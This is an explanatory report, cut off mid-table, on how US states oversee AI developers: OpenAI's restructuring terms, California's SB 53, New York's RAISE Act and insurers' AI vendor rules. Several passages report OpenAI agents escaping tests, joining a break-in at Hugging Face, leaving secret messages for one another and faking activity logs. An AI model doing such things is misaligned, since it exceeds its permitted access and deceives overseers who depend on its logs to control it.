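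OpenAI's directors now have to leave profit out of safety decisions entirely. This departs from ordinary Delaware law, which requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, so they could accept some extra risk for a large enough profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition opposed to the original plan, had this default in mind in May 2025 when it wrote that keeping the nonprofit in control "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to provide more detail.

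The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Inside the company, it already has much of the power over unfinished models that Florida is asking a judge to grant, and its decisions apply wherever OpenAI operates.

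It is less clear how far the committee's authority covers models that OpenAI never releases. Both states mention halting a *release*, and the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal model. However, the committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and a halt is only the most severe of the "mitigation measures" it can require, so it could probably have insisted on a better-isolated test.

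The notice requirements mainly concern corporate structure. The company must notify California before it changes hands, alters its mission, weakens the Foundation's special voting shares or moves its headquarters out of the state. Bonta may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report a safety incident within a set time, although it must keep his office informed about its operations for the regular meetings. A sale of shares to the public would not by itself require the 21 days' notice as long as the Foundation kept control.

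### What happens if OpenAI breaks the terms

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI agreed that San Francisco's state court would resolve disputes. They set no fine for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promise. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given his office complete and accurate information. If the company hid something important, he could challenge the restructuring. But investors have since bought and traded shares on the assumption that the restructuring was final, so a judge would be reluctant to undo it. A narrower order, such as one replacing conflicted directors or giving the safety committee its own staff, would be more realistic.

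The memorandum leaves the state's other legal rights intact, so California can still bring an ordinary charity case or sue under its consumer laws. The Foundation could also sue directors who ignored the mission-only rule, since the rule is in the company's charter. That would be difficult, though, because mostly the same people run the Foundation and the company.

### The dispute over whether the terms are strong enough

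Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds its special voting shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up.

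The mission-only rule is also hard to enforce. A director who wants to launch a model can say that the launch serves humanity, or that the revenue will pay for safety research. To prove a breach, the state would need evidence of the director's real reasons. A record showing that the company went ahead over the safety committee's objection would be far easier to use.

In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the original plan, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but also "a substantial improvement" on that plan, mainly because of the mission-only rule. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI* that the loss of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI is serious, but he credits the attorneys general with preventing a "flagrant misappropriation".

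In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta defends the deal by saying that the concessions he secured ensure OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritises safety. Jennings stressed that the Foundation would be one of the world's largest nonprofits. The comparison with the first proposal favours both attorneys general, because that proposal would have left the nonprofit with no control, whereas the extent of its control is now open to argument.

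OpenAI added the second nonprofit-only director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, if barely. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. A state is unlikely to sue over that, since he is the kind of independent member the critics wanted.

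The same review faults OpenAI for relying on a few part-time directors to oversee safety, and reads the agreement as requiring adequate staff for the committee. The memorandum is less specific. It requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what those are, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee is understaffed, the Foundation may therefore be as much at fault as the company.

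### What the states have done since

In May 2026 a coalition of California nonprofits asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project published a statement by one of its members, Teri Olle, who cited OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public and new evidence from "a high-profile lawsuit", Elon Musk's case against Altman. Documents from the case described a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after its agreement with California.

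Charity law is strict about directors who profit from a charity's dealings, but these were the company's dealings, so a state would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors had failed to supervise the company. Ten attorneys general instead wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, asking it to scrutinize Altman's business interests. Asking a federal agency was sensible because most state attorneys general have no special authority over OpenAI's structure.

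Other states have treated the Foundation as part of the business. The Florida Attorney General's Office named it as a defendant, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) included it in the subpoena over the July break-in. Neither relied on charity law. The October complaints use OpenAI's nonprofit history in their deception claims, which do not require authority to supervise a charity.

Delaware and California both opened investigations after the break-in. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware had served a subpoena by early November. Jennings can examine whether the directors followed the mission-only rule and what the safety committee knew about the test. Those questions matter less under an ordinary consumer statute, which concerns what the company did and what it told its customers.

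Bonta served his own subpoena on 30 September, and in November he sued both the Foundation and the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 of those escapes. He seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law.

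Bonta probably chose his claims partly because the unfair competition law provides for penalties and the 2025 agreement does not. A breach of the agreement would also be harder to prove, since running a dangerous test badly does not show that anyone put profit ahead of the mission. But the suit puts Bonta in an odd position, because he is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of them.

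Neither attorney general appears to have asked a court to enforce the restructuring terms as of early December 2026. The terms may still have helped Bonta's office ask questions early, because it already met OpenAI's leaders every quarter. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

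### Anthropic and other public benefit corporations

Anthropic is also a Delaware PBC, but it has never been a charity. Its investors bought shares in a business, so it holds no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, which greatly affects who can enforce its mission.

Delaware's statute lets only shareholders sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit and public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. Members of the public cannot sue, even those the company promised to benefit, and the statute gives the attorney general no special role.

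Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, a state pension fund could easily own enough shares to bring such a case. It would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The fund's managers may also not want to sue a company for putting too much weight on profit, since they have a duty to the fund's pensioners.

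Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of the company's directors. Because the trust serves a purpose rather than named people, Delaware's attorney general might claim a right to supervise it as a charity. That argument is untested, and it is weaker because the trust's purpose, helping to govern a business, is private.

PBC status is fairly easy to abandon. In Delaware, a majority of the voting shares can usually remove it, although a company's charter can require a larger vote. xAI dropped its Nevada benefit corporation status in 2024. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval to change its stated mission and would have to give California 21 days' notice.

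Selling shares to the public also exposes a company to state securities law. New York's Martin Act lets the attorney general sue over false statements to investors, generally without having to prove intent to deceive. A developer that misled investors about a serious safety problem could face such a suit. These cases can still be hard to prove. New York sued ExxonMobil over what it had told investors about the costs of climate change, and lost after a trial in 2019.

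### Google, Meta and other ordinary companies

Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta have no public mission that a state could enforce. A Delaware court held in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) that the directors of Craigslist, an ordinary corporation, could not adopt a policy that openly rejected making money for shareholders. Alphabet's directors can spend heavily on safety if they think it is good for the business in the long run. But they could not adopt OpenAI's rule of ignoring profit whenever safety is at stake, at least without changing the company's charter.

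Delaware's attorney general can ask the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its powers, including an ordinary one. Courts treat this as a last resort, and a judge seems very unlikely to dissolve Google over a risky experiment. Companies can also move their incorporation to another state, as Tesla and SpaceX did in 2024 when they left Delaware for Texas.

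California has even less control over how Alphabet and Meta govern themselves, although both have their headquarters there. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties, wherever the directors work. Bonta could negotiate over OpenAI's board because a charity held assets in California, but he has no similar claim on Alphabet or Meta.

Federal law limits these powers less than most others a state might use. States decide what a charity's directors owe the public, although the Internal Revenue Service decides whether the charity keeps its federal tax exemption. The Supreme Court also recognised in *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987) that states have long had authority over the corporations they create. OpenAI would find it especially hard to argue that its safety terms are unconstitutional, because it agreed to them in exchange for permission to restructure.

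## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

OpenAI accepted its safety terms because it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. California and New York also have statutes for frontier developers, which apply whether or not a company has agreed to such terms.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original New York bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

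### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws apply to "frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

Most of the duties, and all of the attorney general's penalties, apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, gives the same two thresholds for California. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small lab inside a big company can qualify. A start-up that trains a very large model while its revenue is still below the threshold has only the lighter duties.

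Neither law requires the model to be on sale. This fills a gap in UDAP law, which is hard to apply to a prototype that has no customers. The New York act does require that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California, but it probably would if staff in a New York office used the model.

### What developers must do

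A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe in detail how the company tests for "catastrophic risk", how it responds to the results, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

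When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a company can largely use the same documents in both states. The laws differ more on deadlines, whistleblowers and penalties.

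| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
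| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in the act |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The California deadlines come from a California State Assembly analysis, and the penalty comes from a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page run by the state's Office of Emergency Services, sets out the rule on internal use.

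Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. New York requires it to explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

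California's SB 53 protects employees who warn regulators or their employer about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, though the state's labour law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a serious danger to public safety.

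Whether SB 53 protects employees who disclose information also depends on whom they tell. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a news report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. SB 53 would probably not protect them on those facts, because an outside evaluator is neither a regulator nor their employer.

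### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York put its frontier AI office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time hire in September.

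From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's owners, offices and contact people, and the company must renew it every two years. If the company files nothing or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, on top of any unpaid share of the office's costs.

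The disclosure requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing. The act sets no safety test for the disclosure statement and gives the office no express power to reject a complete one because it thinks a model is dangerous. The office also cannot use DFS's insurance powers on a developer that sells no insurance. DFS's rules on how insurers use AI rest on other statutes.

The office's rule-making power could matter more than the register. The office can require more reporting or publication, including follow-up information after an incident, if that would serve safety and transparency. It could therefore probably require reports on less serious incidents without new legislation. Spangler reports that Hochul also raised the idea of a compulsory "kill switch" for AI. That would probably need legislation, since it would regulate how companies build their systems rather than what they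 report.

Incident reports to the office are exempt from public records requests, but the office can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the reports be sent to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If that worked, an attorney general in a state with no frontier AI law could learn of an incident that the developer never announced.

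The attorney general, Letitia James, brings the larger penalty cases. She announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the act takes effect.

### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

By early December 2026, no penalty, settlement, lawsuit or incident report under SB 53 had become public. The lack of public incident reports doesn't show that none were filed, because California keeps them confidential. Its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

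SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but an official from the Office of Emergency Services told the same hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this results in death or injury
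- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third categories, and the damage was far too small to meet the second, which requires a catastrophe. The incident comes closer to the fourth, which covers deception of the developer, than the August testimony suggests. An investigation published later that month by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to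 see whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. California would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is too far removed from killing 50 people to meet that standard.

California's emergency office defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but harder to accept for models that escaped a test and attacked another company. Duball reports that by the end of September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties about misbehaviour by its models. New York's definition has the same four categories, so its statute would not clearly have required a report either.

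The public accusations under SB 53 have come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

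The second accusation rests on clearer wording. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety documents for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published evaluations under an older document, its Preparedness Framework. It said it was confident it complied and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

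OpenAI could say that it assessed loss of control privately. That would answer the claim that it departed from its framework, but not the whole complaint, because a transparency report must summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The facts are simple enough for the attorney general to use them in a test case. The maximum penalty would be $12 million if a court counted each missing tier as a violation (four categories in each of three releases), or $3 million if it counted each release as one.

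Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has not said publicly whether he agrees with the Midas Project. In September his office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. In November he sued OpenAI under the unfair competition law and for public nuisance.

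### A worked example

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that promises an outside test for loss of control before every release. It then releases a model without the test, under pressure from a competitor, and says in its transparency report that it followed the framework. Two months later, the model deceives the company's monitoring system in a way that clearly counts as a critical safety incident. The company reports the incident 20 days after discovering it.

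| Breach | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the promised test | $1 million | $1 million |
| Falsely stating that it followed the framework | $1 million | $3 million |
| Reporting the incident late | $1 million | $3 million |
| Total | $3 million | $7 million |

New York's total assumes that the second and third breaches count as "subsequent" violations even though the state proves all three in one case. If a court reserved the $3 million maximum for companies that had already paid a penalty, New York's total would also be $3 million. Both totals are maximums, and both laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

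The late report would breach both laws by a wide margin. A report on the tenth day would be late only in New York. Companies may also dispute when the reporting period began. KQED reported that in July, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it somewhat riskier to put off an internal investigation.

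The combined maximum of $10 million is 2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was roughly $13 billion, or about $10 million every seven hours. Delaying a major release by a month to finish a test could easily cost a company more than the penalty for skipping the test.

A general consumer statute can lead to a larger total penalty than SB 53. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the state can try to count each person who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. At that rate, the total exceeds SB 53's $1 million maximum if a court counts more than 400 violations. The larger potential penalty and the power to seek an injunction may explain why Bonta preferred the older law.

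### How disclosure duties strengthen a deception claim

Under an ordinary UDAP law, a developer can lower its risk of a deception claim by saying less about its testing. The two frontier laws require it to publish a framework and a report on each release, so failing to publish is also a violation. Both documents contain statements that can turn out to be false.

The state also has less to prove under SB 53 and the RAISE Act than in an ordinary deception case. It does not have to show that a statement was likely to affect anyone's purchase. If the company departed from its framework, the state does not have to show that any statement was false, because the departure is itself a violation even when the company admits it.

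These documents can help states with no frontier AI law. Arizona's attorney general could compare a framework on OpenAI's website with the company's internal records and allege that any contradiction violates Arizona's consumer fraud statute. OpenAI might object that it published the document because California required it to, not to sell anything. That argument would be weaker if its salespeople also showed the framework to business customers.

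The duties in New York's act add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. James could therefore try to combine the act with an older statute that lets her seek an injunction against repeated illegal acts in business. In California, breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law, so Bonta could probably seek an injunction over an SB 53 violation too.

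Enforcement depends on how specific the company's framework is. A company that promises "appropriate" testing gives the state little to enforce. A company can also drop a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The requirement to describe its methods "in detail" should discourage the vaguest drafting, but no court has decided how much detail is enough.

### What the laws leave out

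Neither law requires a licence to train a model or lets an official approve or stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also lists California's lack of compulsory independent audits and a dedicated regulator. A developer could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it exactly, and comply with both laws while releasing a dangerous model.

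Legislators in both states had considered stronger versions. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. New York's original bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, let the attorney general seek an injunction, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

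### Objections from industry and from safety advocates

AI companies have mainly objected that states should not each write their own rules for a national industry. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had accepted comparable federal or European commitments. Some members of Congress had made a related argument against SB 1047, calling its risks "hypothetical". One of them, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the July incident that he still thought the federal government should regulate instead.

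Much of the complaint about conflicting rules does not apply to these two laws, because New York copied California's thresholds and framework requirements. Both states can accept incident reports that a company makes under an equivalent or stricter federal rule (for California, see the code as published by Counsel Stack). Companies still face two deadlines, a New York register, and any other DFS requirements, but that is a small burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. Federal attempts to block state AI laws threaten both statutes more than the objection about burden does.

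According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request makes the claim that the risks are hypothetical less credible.

Safety advocates say the laws require paperwork instead of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a law should bar companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks and let an agency set minimum standards. The group also warns that SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date as a federal standard. The law relies on an agency to recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, and Congress passes far fewer bills than California's legislature, which passes hundreds annually.

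Defenders of the disclosure approach reply that nobody yet knows which safeguards to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 gives governments the evidence to write better laws later. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the July incident suggests that SB 53 requires too little of it. The law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, one of the most informative failures so far, and the public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them. The Carnegie report also says the state needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

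Newsom now accepts part of the advocates' case. On 18 November his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and widen incident reporting. The proposals would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He has already signed one law creating a framework for independent organisations to assess models and another setting up a register of AI auditors.

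The recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopted them, California could stop a frontier model directly, without first persuading a judge that a consumer or nuisance statute covers it. Until then, SB 53 gives the state no way to block a model's release, even if the developer discloses that the model is dangerous.

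## Insurers that use AI models: regulation of the vendors

Insurance commissioners have little direct authority over AI companies, but they can influence a model through the insurers that use it.

### The rules insurers already follow

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A bulletin is a notice in which a commissioner explains how existing law applies, so a state can issue one without new legislation. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the model bulletin by early 2026.

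Under the bulletin, decisions an insurer makes with AI must comply with the same laws on unfair trade practices, claims and rates as decisions its staff make. The insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with stricter controls where a mistake would hurt consumers more. It should investigate a vendor before buying a system and, where it can, negotiate a contract that gives it audit rights and requires the vendor to cooperate with regulators. An examiner can ask the insurer for records of all this, but the vendor itself has no duties under the bulletin.

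Colorado went further with a 2021 law that restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores, social media habits, purchases and court records, and of algorithms that rely on such data. Use of the data is unfairly discriminatory if the data correlate with race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, people with that characteristic fare disproportionately badly, and the difference is larger than their losses and costs reasonably explain. If an insurer used a model to charge one group 30 percent more when that group's claims cost only 10 percent more, it would struggle to defend most of the gap.

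Colorado's commissioner applies the law to one type of insurance at a time. Governance rules took effect for life insurers in 2023, and a 2025 amendment extended them to private car and health insurance but not to home insurance. An insurer that buys its model from a vendor remains responsible for following the rules.

New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter in July 2024 on insurers' use of AI and outside data in pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). Under the letter, an insurer should test whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a lawful and fair reason, and must then look for a less discriminatory method that serves the same purpose. The insurer may not rely on a vendor's assurance alone that a product doesn't discriminate, or cite the vendor's trade secrets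 to excuse a vague explanation to a customer it has turned down. The letter imposes no obligations on vendors, but a vendor that refuses to explain its model is a risky supplier for a New York insurer because of these rules.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that the state had proposed ongoing tests of insurers' AI and a requirement that insurers have a way to halt unauthorised actions by an AI system.

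### The 12-state pilot of the evaluation tool

In March 2026, 12 states began testing a common set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about AI governance: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The NAIC first called the document the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Examiners use it under their existing powers over insurers, and it is not a new law or a certification scheme.

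A version revised after feedback from the pilot, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each part of its business, and how many of its models directly affect consumers or its finances. It counts generative and agentic models separately from older statistical ones.
- Exhibit B covers the insurer's governance programme, including how it tests systems that vendors supply.
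- Exhibit C asks for details of each high-risk model: who built it, whether the insurer can modify it, what its limits are and when someone last tested it.
- Exhibit D lists 25 kinds of data, from aerial images to social media, and asks which vendor supplied each.

An examiner can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer's use of AI turns out to be minor. During the pilot, some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

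Insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the project before it began, when ten companies were due to take part (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The regulators accepted some of the feedback and clarified when an examiner should narrow the inquiry, but they also made some requests more demanding. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, lists an explicit request for an inventory of models and a new question on how the insurer oversees third-party models.

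That new question matters because insurers often have little control over their suppliers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that insurers can find it much harder to obtain the right to test a vendor's system, or notice of important updates, than other safeguards. He also pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same model or cloud provider, so one weakness could affect them all. An examiner looking at one insurer at a time could easily miss that. The supplement would help a little, since a state could compare the vendors insurers name. But Exhibit C covers who supplied the insurer's model, not which general-purpose model the supplier built it on.

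### From compulsory registration to a voluntary register

The NAIC's plan would let commissioners deal directly with vendors of data and models. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), which the NAIC published for comment in December. The draft would have required vendors to register before any insurer could use their data or models for a function that directly affects consumers, and regulators would have reviewed each vendor's governance programme before accepting its registration.

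By March 2026 the working group had agreed to start with pricing and underwriting and to build a register focused on governance, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The plan still included significant registration and review requirements, but the group was considering industry comments that might narrow them, according to the law firm Foley's note on the same session, *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The NAIC's July draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies.

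| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance covered | All types | Property and casualty |
| Functions covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, medical reviews, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before use | Voluntary, in a shared NAIC register |
| Review of the vendor's governance | Needed for full registration | No approval step |
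| Filing the model with the state | At the state's discretion, based on risk | With the insurer's filing or separately, under existing state rules |
| Yearly statement by a senior person | Governance works and complies with insurance law | Governance works, and the data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them |
| If the vendor withholds information | State may bar insurers from using the model | State may bar insurers from using the data or model |

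Neither draft sets a fine for vendors. Vendors would instead lose customers, because a commissioner can tell insurers to stop using a product but may have no power to punish the company that made it. The December draft stated that vendors would be subject to "limited regulatory jurisdiction".

A vendor that registered under the July draft would have to describe its ownership, its governance and the purpose, inputs and limits of its models. It would also have to name the insurers that bought them, report material changes and answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. The customer list may be the most useful part for a commissioner, because it would show how many insurers depend on one product.

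Interested parties sent 11 comment letters on the July draft. Their objections fall into five themes, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

One good objection is that vendors would have to certify compliance they cannot control. The same score can be lawful for one insurer to use and unlawful for another, for example if the second insurer uses it to refuse customers in a state that forbids refusals on that ground. Regulators could fix this by having vendors attest only to facts about their own products, such as whether they tested the products for bias.

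Vendors also doubt that registration is really voluntary. Under the July draft, a vendor that never registers must still give regulators the information they request about a product in use, or risk a ban on the product and the loss of its insurance customers.

Confidentiality is harder to settle because each state would apply its own open records law to the material it received, although the NAIC is not subject to any of these laws. The NAIC therefore promises to share material that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that can keep it secret, and some states may need new statutes to do so. Vendors may also worry about theft, since the NAIC suffered a cybersecurity incident a few weeks before the August meeting.

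The remaining complaints are that the draft does not objectively define a material change and duplicates filings states already require. The missing definition is a real problem for AI products because developers update them often. A threshold based on results would help, such as a duty to report any update that changes more than a set share of customers' scores.

The committee hoped to have the framework ready for adoption in the autumn. The working group scheduled a session for 16 November 2026, according to the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). As of early December, there was no known vote to adopt either the vendor framework or the evaluation supplement. Even after adoption, many states would probably need legislation to impose duties on a vendor.

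### An example: a score for home insurance

Suppose an insurer covers 50,000 homes at an average premium of $2,000 a year. A specialist vendor sells it a property condition score for each home, on a scale of 0 to 100. The vendor sends aerial photos and building records to a frontier developer's model, which returns a description of each roof. The vendor's own statistical model turns the description into a score, and the insurer charges 25 percent more for any home that scores below 40.

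The developer then replaces its model with a newer version that mistakes solar panels for roof damage, and 3,000 more homes score below 40. Their owners each pay about $500 more a year, or about $1.5 million in total, although nobody at the insurer or the vendor changed anything.

| Company | What the commissioner can demand now | What the July draft would add |
|---|---|---|
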